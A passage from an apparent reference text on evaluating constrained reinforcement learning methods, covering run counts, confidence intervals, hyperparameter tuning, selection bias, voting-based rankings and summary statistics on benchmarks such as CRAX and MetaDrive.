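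The intervals also differ greatly in width between tasks, which the averages don't show. With ten runs, the half-width was only about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but it stayed near 30% on Point Push, Walker Pathway and Spider Lift, a task in which a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some feet off the ground. The appendix gives the 30% figure for these three tasks at ten runs, but the main text gives it for the hardest tasks at 20 runs. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to runs in which the agent never learns a useful policy.

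With three runs, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so their order was unresolved. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to agree. Such agreement is likely when a method fails only occasionally. If one run in five fails, three runs will include no failure 51% of the time, making the method look better and more consistent than it is. Twenty runs will include no failure about 1% of the time.

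Papers on offline methods commonly report three runs. The CRAX percentages don't apply directly to these methods, since offline runs share their data and may vary less. But three runs are too few to show that the variation is small, because an interval computed from so few runs is unreliable. The three Constrained Decision Transformer runs described earlier fell on both sides of their limit, so offline runs can also differ widely.

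### Repeating the same experiment

Tetteh and Fleming also trained the version with the bonus a second time, with five runs per setting. They meant to test a different calibration of the bonus, but the new calibration never took effect on MetaDrive, so these runs accidentally repeated the same configuration. The table shows average catastrophe rates.

| MetaDrive setting | PPO-Lagrangian | With bonus, first set | With bonus, repeat |
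|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |

On the Medium setting, the bonus looks slightly harmful in the first set and helpful in the repeat. On Hard, the reduction shrinks from 12.2 points to 4.0 in the repeat. The two sets shared four seed numbers on Hard, but the average rate over those four differed by 11.5 points. One likely reason the same seed numbers gave different results is that MetaDrive can place traffic at random, independently of the seed that selects the map.

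Repeats on a simulated race track from Safety-Gymnasium also varied. In five pairs of runs with identical configurations, returns differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run's cost was more than twice the other's at some point in training. A difference at one point in training is weaker evidence than a difference at the end, but it matters when comparing learning curves or picking a checkpoint. On a harder version of the track, two runs with the same seed and configuration had average costs of 32.6 and 12.1 over the last ten rounds of training. The cost limit was 25, so only the second run met it.

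The averaging period can have a similar effect. In two PPO-Lagrangian runs on that harder track, the average cost was 20.9 in the final round of training but 41.4 over the last ten rounds. An evaluator should fix this period in advance too.

### Comparing two methods

To judge whether one method is better than another, it is more direct and useful to estimate the difference between them than to compute a separate interval for each. These are the catastrophe rates of the 20 runs on MetaDrive Hard, in ascending order.

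| Version | Rate in each run (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14, 22, 24, 26, 26, 32, 34, 34, 44, 60 | 31.6 |
| With bonus | 6, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20, 20, 24, 24, 40 | 19.4 |

#### An interval for the difference

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. A program draws ten of the first row's values at random, allowing repeats, does the same for the second row, and records the difference between the two averages. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Tetteh and Fleming obtained a reduction of 12.2 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8. The bonus probably lowers the catastrophe rate on this setting, but by a very uncertain amount. The interval reflects only the variation among these 20 runs, and the higher average rate in the repeat suggests that the true effect may lie towards the lower end. Part of the reduction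 may also come from cars that barely drive, since 29% of the episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little return, compared with 5% without it.

With three runs per method, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, because resampling can only reuse the three observed values. On MetaDrive Easy, the rates were 10%, 12% and 20% without the bonus and 20%, 28% and 50% with it. The bootstrap interval for the increase runs from 5.3 to 35.3 points, which suggests that the bonus does harm. A permutation test gives weaker evidence. If the bonus had no effect, all 20 ways of dividing the six rates into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of the 20 give an increase at least as large as the observed one, so chance alone would produce such an increase 10% of the time. Even without ties, a comparison of three runs with three cannot give a one-sided probability below 1 in 20.

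#### The chance that one beats the other

A difference between averages can come from one terrible run. The probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other is less sensitive to such outliers:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n_X n_Y}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf 1[x_i<y_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[x_i=y_j]\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the rates of individual runs of methods X and Y, and $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the numbers of runs. The formula counts the pairs in which X has the lower rate, with each tie counted as half. On MetaDrive Hard, the version with the bonus has the lower rate in 83 of the 100 pairs. Someone who trained each version once would therefore see a lower rate with the bonus about five times in six. This probability doesn't measure how large the differences are, so it should be reported with the difference in averages.

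Tetteh and Fleming also compare runs with the same seed number, and the bonus does better in nine of the ten pairs. This pairing adds little, even though nine in ten is higher than 83%, because runs that shared a seed were no more alike in these data than other runs. Using the pairs would make the estimated difference less precise. Pairing helps only if the shared seed sets something that affects both methods in the same way, such as a difficult map.

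#### How many runs are enough

A rough calculation before the experiment shows what it can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a true gap $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. The table applies this to MetaDrive Hard and to CRAX. The CRAX standard deviations are estimates based on the ten-run intervals, which average over methods and over return and cost.

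| Comparison | Standard deviation | Gap | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Hard, catastrophe rate | 11.3 points | 12.2 points | 14 |
| MetaDrive Hard, catastrophe rate | 11.3 points | 5 points | 80 |
| Point Goal | 7% | 8% | 12 |
| Hardest CRAX tasks | 42% | 50% | 12 |
| Hardest CRAX tasks | 42% | 8% | about 430 |

With three runs per method, the gap has to be about 2.3 times the standard deviation, which is 16% on Point Goal and 96% on the hardest tasks. The formula understates the gap needed with so few runs, because it treats $s$ as known, and it is a poor fit for tasks where runs occasionally fail completely. It is still good enough to show that three runs usually can't rank methods with similar results, and that on the hardest tasks even 20 runs can only distinguish methods whose results are far apart.

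### Tuning can change the winner

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for unsuitable settings. The main CRAX results use settings that other researchers had tuned for walking robots without safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues tested how much the settings matter on the easiest level of Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach. They changed one setting at a time and did three training runs of 300 million steps for each value.

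Two of the settings had large effects. PPO's clip limits how much one update can gain by changing the probability of an action. A value of 0.3 allows changes of about 30%, and 0.1 allows about 10%. The entropy coefficient sets the size of the bonus the policy gets for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration. The table gives returns, with costs in brackets.

| Task and setting | FOCOPS | P3O | PID-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
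|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, base settings | 50.3 (24.2) | 34.0 (25.3) | 31.4 (25.2) | 25.3 (24.6) |
| Push, clip 0.1 | has no clip | 82.1 (25.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| Push, entropy 0.02 | 29.3 (24.8) | 74.5 (25.7) | 69.7 (24.9) | 70.1 (25.0) |
| Reacher, base settings | 112.9 (24.3) | 28.9 (32.2) | 48.8 (25.4) | 38.0 (25.6) |
| Reacher, clip 0.1 | has no clip | 116.4 (22.1) | 94.6 (24.1) | 108.7 (24.3) |
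| Reacher, entropy 0.02 | 111.5 (24.3) | 65.8 (22.3) | 110.5 (24.4) | 117.3 (24.3) |

With the base settings, a clip of 0.3 and an entropy coefficient of 0.005, FOCOPS clearly leads on both tasks. On Point Push, lowering the clip to 0.1 more than doubles the return of the other three methods and puts them all well ahead of FOCOPS. On Reacher Reach, raising the entropy coefficient triples PPO-Lagrangian's return and puts it slightly ahead of FOCOPS.

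Even with only three runs, chance is unlikely to explain the change on Point Push, because all three methods improved by a similar amount and a clip of 0.2 gave returns between those at 0.3 and 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's lead on Reacher Reach is much less certain, because FOCOPS with a different discount factor reached 116.8, almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian's 117.3.

Even when every method gets the same settings, the choice of settings can change the ranking. On Point Push, with an entropy coefficient of zero, FOCOPS gets a return of 53.5 and the other three methods get less than 10. With a coefficient of 0.02, FOCOPS falls to 29.3 and the others reach about 70 or more. An experimenter could present either result as a fair comparison.

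Tuning changed cost far less than return. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS kept their cost within 2 of the limit in all but two of the settings tried, because their multipliers adjust until the cost is near the limit, whatever the other settings are. Tuning therefore mostly raised their return at a given cost, bringing them closer to the Pareto frontier. P3O was less steady on Reacher Reach, where its cost reached 49.8 in one setting. Sauté was the clearest exception. On Point Goal, raising the discount on its safety budget from 0.99 to 0.999 cut its cost from 93.6 to 0.2 and its return from 34.6 to −0.6.

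FOCOPS improved with tuning too. In a second sweep, Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings specific to each safety method and trained for 500 million steps. A weaker penalty on changing the policy raised FOCOPS's return on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, still below the 81 or more that the other methods reached in 300 million steps. On Reacher Reach, a faster multiplier raised its return from 120.7 to 131.0, the highest of any feasible result in the two sweeps. On Point Goal, the best results of all four methods were between 37 and 38. Tuning reversed the order on one task, left it uncertain on another, and nearly removed the differences on the third.

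Neither sweep included CRPO, so we can't tell from the comparison how much it would gain from tuning. Changing one setting at a time also misses combinations, such as a low clip with a high entropy coefficient.

#### Why the base scores don't match

The sweeps and the main CRAX results give different returns for the same base settings. On Reacher Reach the gap is large:

| Experiment | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS | Sauté |
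|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, ten runs, 500 million steps | 100.2 | 89.4 | 98.6 | 149.4 | 176.6 |
| Second sweep, three runs, 500 million steps | 56.8 | 67.9 | 31.4 | 120.7 | 24.8 |
| First sweep, three runs, 300 million steps | 38.0 | 48.8 | 28.9 | 112.9 | not included |

The small number of runs is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, even though Reacher Reach is one of the tasks on which three runs gave a falsely narrow interval. Shorter training explains part of the gap in the first sweep, but runs in the second sweep were as long as those in the main experiment, and all five methods still scored lower. If each method were equally likely to score above or below its ten-run average, all five would score below it only once in 32 attempts.

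The measurement method may also have differed. Tomilin and colleagues describe their scores in one place as averages over 128 test episodes of the final policy, and in another as totals from training episodes. Training episodes include exploration, which can lower the return on a task that needs precise movement. The cause can't be determined from the published details. Comparisons within one sweep are still fair, but PPO-Lagrangian's 117.3 in the first sweep does not beat FOCOPS's 149.4 in the main results.

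### The multiplier's learning rate and the software

Constrained methods have an additional setting to tune, the learning rate of the Lagrange multiplier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that two Lagrangian methods were very sensitive to this rate, and that higher rates could make performance much worse. They advised letting the multiplier learn far more slowly than the policy. But Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier learns slowly, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

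The effect was weaker for PPO-Lagrangian in the CRAX sweep. Raising the rate from 3 to 30 barely changed the return on Point Goal. On Reacher Reach, it lowered the return from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3, which is over the limit. Both effects are small next to those of the clip and the entropy coefficient, so a developer who tunes only the safety settings may miss most of the possible improvement.

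The same learning rate can also have different effects in different software, so copying it from one library to another doesn't reproduce the method. CRAX applies its rate of 3 to the excess cost per step. OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe learning methods, uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent ones. In two of Tetteh and Fleming's runs with a rate of 0.035, the cost first exceeded the limit by 45 and by 150, yet the multiplier rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. Under the textbook rule, it would have risen by 1.6 and 5.3.

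Other details of the code also matter. In the speed-task comparison of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium described earlier, the Safety-Gymnasium runs used OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian. It began training with a return of about −175, compared with −10 in CRAX, because it samples actions without bounds and is penalized for extreme ones. It also exceeded the cost limit by more during training. The final results were similar, but a comparison stopped after one million steps would have shown one version clearly ahead, even though both implement the same algorithm.

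A new method can look like an advance if researchers compare it with a weak version of the baseline. On the harder race track, Tetteh and Fleming compared their method, which had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. The version with matching training settings had a rate of 2.5%. The other had a rate of 18.3%, but it made a quarter as many update passes over each batch of data and started its multiplier at zero. Their method therefore ranks below the first baseline and above the second. The two baselines also had different seeds and only two and three runs, so the settings may not account for the whole gap between them. None of the policies completed even the first stage of the route, so these figures don't show which method drives more safely.

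### Dividing a fixed compute budget

A comparison needs one run for every combination of method, task, setting and seed. How many runs are practical depends heavily on the simulator. A 500-million-step PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, so 240 runs take about two days. A one-million-step PPO-Lagrangian run on MetaDrive Hard took Tetteh and Fleming 4.7 hours on average, so 240 runs would take about 47 days on one processor.

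Suppose each method has a budget of 240 runs over eight tasks.

| Plan | Tuning runs | Final runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 30 |
| Eight settings, three runs each, on every task | 192 | 6 |
| Eight settings, three runs each, on two tasks | 48 | 24 |

The first plan measures precisely how well the default settings work. That helps someone who will use the defaults, but it can be a poor guide to the methods themselves, as Point Push shows. The second plan finds good settings for each task but leaves too few runs to measure the results on the harder tasks. The third is usually the best compromise. It assumes that good settings carry over between tasks, which the CRAX sweeps partly support, since on all three tasks a clip of 0.1 improved all three methods that use a clip. The two tuning tasks should differ, and the final table should mark them, because methods may do better on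 tasks they were tuned on.

Every method, including the baselines, should get the same number of tuning runs. This is not quite enough to make the comparison fair if one method has many more settings that matter, but it prevents the most common unfairness, in which developers tune the new method for months and run the baseline once with its defaults.

An evaluator can also screen settings in stages, for example by trying 12 settings with two runs each, keeping the best four, and adding more runs for each of those. Two runs are enough to discard a setting with a third of the best return, but not to choose between settings that differ by a few percent, where a wrong choice lowers the return only slightly.

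For a fixed total number of final runs, the standard error of an average over tasks is smallest when the number of runs on each task is proportional to that task's standard deviation. For two tasks with standard deviations of 7 and 42 percentage points, ten runs on each give the average a standard error of 6.7 points, while three runs on the steadier task and 17 on the other reduce it to 5.5. The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from pilot or tuning runs, not from the final results. If the claim is about tasks in general, adding tasks may be a better use of the budget than adding seeds.

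### Separate seeds for tuning and final results

A setting's published score should come from different runs than those used to select it. If 11 settings are equally good, runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each setting gets three runs, the best of the 11 averages is expected to be about 9 points above the true value by chance. The tuned method would therefore appear to lead an equally good baseline with only one setting by about 9 points. With five settings, the false lead would be about 7 points.

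Training the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias. The new average will often be lower than the one that won the selection, and it is the one to publish. The base settings in the CRAX tables avoid this problem because Tomilin and colleagues did not pick them for their sweep scores. The best sweep scores are subject to selection bias, and nobody has yet confirmed them with new runs. On Point Push the improvement is too large for selection to explain, but a half-point lead on Reacher Reach could easily disappear.

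Test scenarios with new seed numbers can still repeat training scenarios. Tetteh and Fleming tested their MetaDrive policies on scenarios numbered 10,000 to 10,049, outside the apparent range of the 10,000 training scenarios. The software uses the remainder after dividing each number by 10,000, so these were scenarios 0 to 49, which the policies might already have seen in training. Tetteh and Fleming noticed this and describe their results as performance on familiar scenarios only.

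## Combining tasks into one ranking

Each method gets a return and a cost on every task in a test suite, and most papers then reduce these numbers to one ranking. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues count how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level each method wins. They also report each method's safe share, the percentage of these combinations on which it is feasible.

| Method | Wins | Safe share |
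|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins but only the fourth-highest safe share. PPO-Lagrangian has the highest safe share but a quarter of P3O's wins.

### What wins and safe share leave out

Counting wins gives credit only to the feasible method with the highest return. On the third level of Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian reached 94% of the winner's return but earned no credit. The size of the lead doesn't affect the count either. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where the robot has to keep four feet off the ground, no feasible method learned to walk. P3O won with a return of 0.1 because the other four feasible methods had 0.0. That win counts as much as P3O's win on the third level of Point Goal, where its return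 was 56.0 and the only other feasible method had 7.0.

Safe share has the opposite weakness, since a policy that hardly moves can score well. FOCOPS was feasible on 20 levels, but on ten of them its return was less than a fifth of the winner's. It barely walked on Humanoid Velocity, yet all three levels of that task count towards its 83% safe share.

Both counts also treat the 24 levels as separate evidence, although they come from only eight tasks. Three of P3O's eight wins are on Spider Lift, and three of FOCOPS's six are on Point Push. If winning a task required winning at least two of its levels, P3O would win two tasks, FOCOPS and CRPO would win one each, and the other four would have no winner. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art results, argues that adding tasks stabilises a ranking only if the tasks provide independent evidence. Tasks in one benchmark often share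 design choices and data, so a longer list of them can look like stronger evidence than it is.

### Removing one method reorders the others

A method's wins also depend on which other methods the evaluator included. Suppose Tomilin and colleagues had left out P3O. Each of its eight wins would go to the next-best feasible method:

| Level that P3O won | New winner | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 3 | PPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 |
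| Humanoid Velocity, 2 | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,594 |
| Spider Lift, 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 15.5 |
| Spider Lift, 2 | PID-Lagrangian | 10.2 |
| Humanoid Height, 3 | PID-Lagrangian | 2,658 |
| Humanoid Height, 2 | CRPO | 2,013 |
| Walker Pathway, 1 | Sauté | 9,095 |
| Spider Lift, 3 | four methods tie | 0.0 |

With the tied level left out, FOCOPS now leads with six wins, followed by PPO-Lagrangian with five and CRPO with four. These counts are this reference's own calculation from the published averages. CRPO previously led PPO-Lagrangian by three wins to two and is now behind it, although neither method's results have changed. PPO-Lagrangian's second place depends on the first level of Spider Lift, where it beat PID-Lagrangian by 15.5 to 15.4. If PID-Lagrangian had won that level, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and CRPO would have four wins each.

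Counting wins violates what voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two candidates depend only on how voters compare those two. It is the same as plurality voting, with each level counting as one vote for the method that did best on it. P3O won three levels on which PPO-Lagrangian came second but only one on which CRPO did, so including P3O took more wins from PPO-Lagrangian than from CRPO. Safe share doesn't have this problem, because it compares each method's cost with the limit and not with other methods' results.

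Adding a model can still change how the others rank when lower places also earn points. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) give an example with three models and nine tasks, ranking each model by how often it beats a randomly chosen opponent on a random task. Two models tie for first place. A fourth model is then added that loses to one of the leaders on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. This breaks the tie, even though the original three models keep the same order on every task.

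In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real data for 44 of 57 exam subjects. They ranked language models on each subject by averaging the models' ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. On world history, adding an old Llama 2 model, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to below GPT-3.5.

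Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule can avoid all such problems if it uses only the order of the methods on each task. With at least three methods, no such rule can do all of the following for every possible set of results:

- produce a complete ranking without contradictions
- rank A above B whenever every task does
- prevent any single task from deciding every comparison by itself
- respect the independence of irrelevant alternatives

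Zhang and Hardt also found that, across 18 benchmarks for language and vision models, the more the models' order varied between tasks, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have affected it. Designers of safety suites deliberately include tasks that suit different methods, so the overall rankings from these suites are likely to be sensitive to such changes too.

### Other voting rules

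*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes that evaluators choose a voting rule openly, according to the properties they care about. The paper applies nine rules to published scores of eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. All nine rules rank Rainbow first. A3C comes second under plurality because it was the best agent on many games, but it comes fourth or fifth under seven of the other eight rules. Its position depends on how much weight the rule gives to first places, and differences in that weight also explain much of the disagreement about FOCOPS.

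Several of the nine rules compare candidates in pairs, based on which one more voters prefer. The following table counts the levels each method wins in these comparisons on CRAX. A feasible method beats an infeasible one, and if both are feasible, the one with the higher return wins. The remaining levels are ties, because both methods are infeasible or their returns are equal. These counts are this reference's own calculation.

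| Comparison | Levels won by the first | Levels won by the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O and PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| P3O and FOCOPS | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| P3O and CRPO | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| FOCOPS and CRPO | 13 | 9 | 2 |

P3O beats each of the other seven methods in the suite on more levels than it loses. PPO-Lagrangian does the same against every method except P3O, so it ranks second. It is often good without being the best, which is why it has fewer wins than CRPO even though it beats CRPO on 18 levels to 5. That comparison depends heavily on the strict cost limit, because on eight of the 18 levels CRPO had the higher return but exceeded the limit, usually by a small amount.

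Removing P3O doesn't change the other three comparisons in the table. Pairwise voting can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The four methods in the table form no cycle, but Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of their 57 subjects when they searched over groups of three metrics. They show that cycles can't occur if the voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the methods can be placed on one line so that each voter has a favourite position and ranks methods lower the further they are from it. A line from cautious to bold might work for constrained methods, but tasks also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to learn.

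Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can handle cycles. It gives each method a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would be preferred on balance. A method that beats all the others gets a probability of 1, as P3O would here, while methods in a cycle share the probability. Maximal lotteries is the only one of the nine rules they list as meeting all their conditions, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

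They also list approval voting as meeting that condition, but it does so only if each voter judges candidates against a fixed standard. In their version, each voter approves its top few candidates, so removing one lets another move up. In a safety suite, a method could instead earn approval on each task where it is feasible and reaches a predetermined return. Like safe share, the resulting score would not depend on which other methods are compared, but it would give no credit to robots that stand still. The evaluator would have to justify the required returns, though, and would lose information about how far each method exceeds them.

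Every voting rule discards the size of the differences between methods, so a return of 15.5 against 15.4 counts as one vote, just as 56.0 against 7.0 does. Voting also counts differences caused by noise as preferences. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a similar proposal for language benchmarks, acknowledges that adding a new system can change the order of the others under its rules.

### The interquartile mean and related measures

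Averaging scores across tasks preserves the size of the differences between methods, but one unusual task can dominate the result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed measures that are less sensitive to outliers and are reported with their uncertainty. Many later papers use these measures, which are computed from normalised scores $x_{m,n}$ for $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, where a higher score is better.

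The interquartile mean (IQM) puts all $MN$ scores in one list, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1, with no credit for exceeding it:

$$\mathrm{OG}_\gamma=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(\gamma-x_{m,n},\,0)$$

A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every score $\tau$, it plots the fraction of runs that did better:

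$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{m,n}>\tau]$$

A method whose curve is above another's everywhere is better by any reasonable average. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the distribution matters.

Agarwal and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task so that every resampled dataset keeps $N$ runs per task. Because it pools many tasks, it can work with fewer runs per task than a bootstrap on one task. They found good coverage with as few as ten runs, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

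#### What the re-analysis found

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" uses Atari 100k as its main case study. This benchmark is a set of 26 video games on which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. The paper reports 100 training runs for each of five algorithms, and draws smaller samples from those runs to show what a typical paper might have reported. At the time, papers usually ran three to five seeds and compared median scores across games.

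Medians had wide confidence intervals even with 50 runs. Using them to detect a 25% improvement of one algorithm over another took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Medians from few runs were also biased. For the algorithm SPR, the difference between the expected median with five runs and with 100 was more than a third of its improvement over a competitor. The IQM had much narrower confidence intervals and needed fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

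They then re-examined published comparisons on other benchmarks:

- On the full Atari benchmark of 55 games, the order of the algorithms changed between the median and the IQM. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as reaching human level on every game.
- On six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had claimed to beat.
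- On Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, a method called UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of outperforming PLR, which it had supposedly improved on. Several other claimed improvements had a probability of 50–70%.

These results strongly support reporting uncertainty, but they are weaker support for any particular average because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, each average captures only one aspect of performance.

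#### Later criticism

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that scores on Atari 100k differ so much between games that the IQM trims whole games rather than a few unlucky runs. An algorithm's IQM is therefore a poor measure of its performance on the games where it scores lowest.

*R2R2* (2026) introduces a method meant to stop agents from failing when they reuse stored experience intensively. The method's lead over others is larger by the ordinary mean than by the interquartile mean (IQM). The paper attributes this to occasional collapses in the other methods, which the IQM drops along with the rest of the bottom quarter of scores. The method was designed to prevent such collapses, so the IQM understates its benefit.

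In *SUN* (2026), on exploration in mazes and other tasks, the mean, median, interquartile mean (IQM) and optimality gap all rank the same method first but rank the others differently. One variant is second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it fails in some runs on the two hardest mazes. The paper still prefers the IQM as a measure of typical performance. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shares this preference and uses both the IQM and the optimality gap, but reports that the apparent best algorithm depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

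#### The same measures applied to CRAX

The following table compares these averages on the CRAX results. A method's score on a level is its return divided by the best feasible return, or zero if the method is infeasible. The scores and averages were calculated for this reference from the published averages for each level, because the results of individual runs are not available. They leave out the third level of Spider Lift. Each method has 23 scores, so the IQM drops the five highest and five lowest.

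| Method | Wins | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 7 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| CRPO | 3 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

PPO-Lagrangian is slightly ahead by the mean, and P3O is slightly ahead by the IQM. P3O scored zero on seven of these levels because it was infeasible there, and the IQM drops five of those zeros. Given the noise in the results, both differences are too small to matter. The rank of FOCOPS changes much more clearly, from second by wins to fourth by every average, because it does very well at pushing boxes and reaching targets but very poorly at walking. For someone who needs a robot arm, FOCOPS's results on that task are more useful than any of these columns.

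### Why costs should not be trimmed

Agarwal and colleagues designed the IQM for scores such as returns. If an evaluator applies it to costs, it can make a dangerous method look safe. Suppose the limit is 25 and each method has eight runs:

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each run | six at 20, two at 90 | eight at 26 |
| Mean | 37.5 | 26 |
| IQM | 20 | 26 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 90 | 26 |

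The IQM drops the two runs at 90 as outliers, so X counts as safe and Y as unsafe. But someone who trains X has a one-in-four chance of getting a policy whose cost is more than three times the limit, while the cost of every Y run is only 4% above the limit.

Trimming across tasks causes the same problem. In Bai and colleagues' results over 17 tasks, most of FISOR's high average cost ratio came from the four Circle tasks. The IQM drops the four lowest and four highest of 17 values, and here the four highest would be the Circle tasks. The average of the remaining nine couldn't exceed 0.95, so FISOR would seem to meet its limits.

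Trimming high returns makes sense because an unusually good run or task may not reflect normal performance. But safety limits exist to prevent very high costs, so a summary of costs should include the untrimmed mean and some measure of the upper tail, such as the average of the worst quarter or the highest cost on any task. Trimming low returns is reasonable if a failed run only means training again, but not if the developer can train only once or cannot recognise a failure.

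The other tools are easier to apply to costs. Let $C$ be a run's cost and $d$ the limit. A performance profile of the cost ratio $C/d$ shows the share of runs above 1, above 2 and so on, and so shows how often a method breaks the limit and by how much. The optimality gap also has a natural counterpart, the average of $\max(C/d-1,\,0)$. Like the relative violation in Safety Gym, it gives no credit for costs below the limit.

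### Whether a reliable ranking is affordable

In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that better statistics can't make most rankings reliable, because researchers can't practically do enough runs. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic environments to closely approximate the true results. They then simulated 1,000 evaluations at each of several sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds.

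In one example from Jordan and colleagues, with 50 seeds on each of five environments, several algorithms' confidence intervals overlapped with the leader's, so any of them might have been the best. Most published comparisons use ten seeds or fewer. Jordan and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals missed the true values too often with few seeds, and they advise against relying on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten can be enough, but the benchmarks differ, and Jordan and colleagues require the intervals for all the algorithms to be correct at the same time.

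#### Adversarial task weights

An evaluator who gives every task the same weight has still made a choice, and another choice might favour a different algorithm. Jordan and colleagues therefore also test adversarial weights, which come from a game between two players. One player chooses algorithms to get a high score, and the other chooses tasks to keep it low:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_i\,q_j\,s_{ij}$$

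Here $s_{ij}$ is the normalised score of algorithm $i$ on task $j$, and $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the weights on algorithms and tasks. This version is simplified, because in their experiments the second player also chooses the reference algorithm for normalising scores.

Suppose P scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, and Q scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, P leads by 0.60 to 0.55. The second player, who sets the weights adversarially, shifts weight to the second task, where P is weak, until both algorithms score 0.56. The weights are then about 0.45 and 0.55.

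These weights make it harder to favour an algorithm by choosing the tasks, but they also make near-ties more likely. Jordan and colleagues conclude that identifying the top algorithm with these weights could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm dominates on every task. In the example, P and Q are exactly tied, so even unlimited runs would not separate them.

Adversarial weighting can also discard most of the evidence. When Lanctot and colleagues applied a version of it to the 54 Atari games, it gave weight to only four games and produced a four-way tie for first place. After they added the scores of a human and an agent acting at random, it again gave weight to four games, only one of which was in the first set. The method is therefore unsuitable for evaluators who want a result that doesn't depend on the choice of competitors.

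#### Choosing without a reliable ranking

Jordan and colleagues want researchers to soften their claims about rankings rather than give up benchmarks. They also want researchers to add experiments that test how an algorithm works, which often need fewer runs. A benchmark could then check whether an idea still works outside a controlled setting. In their survey of 144 papers from a major 2022 conference, 91% included a benchmark comparison but only 35% included such an experiment.

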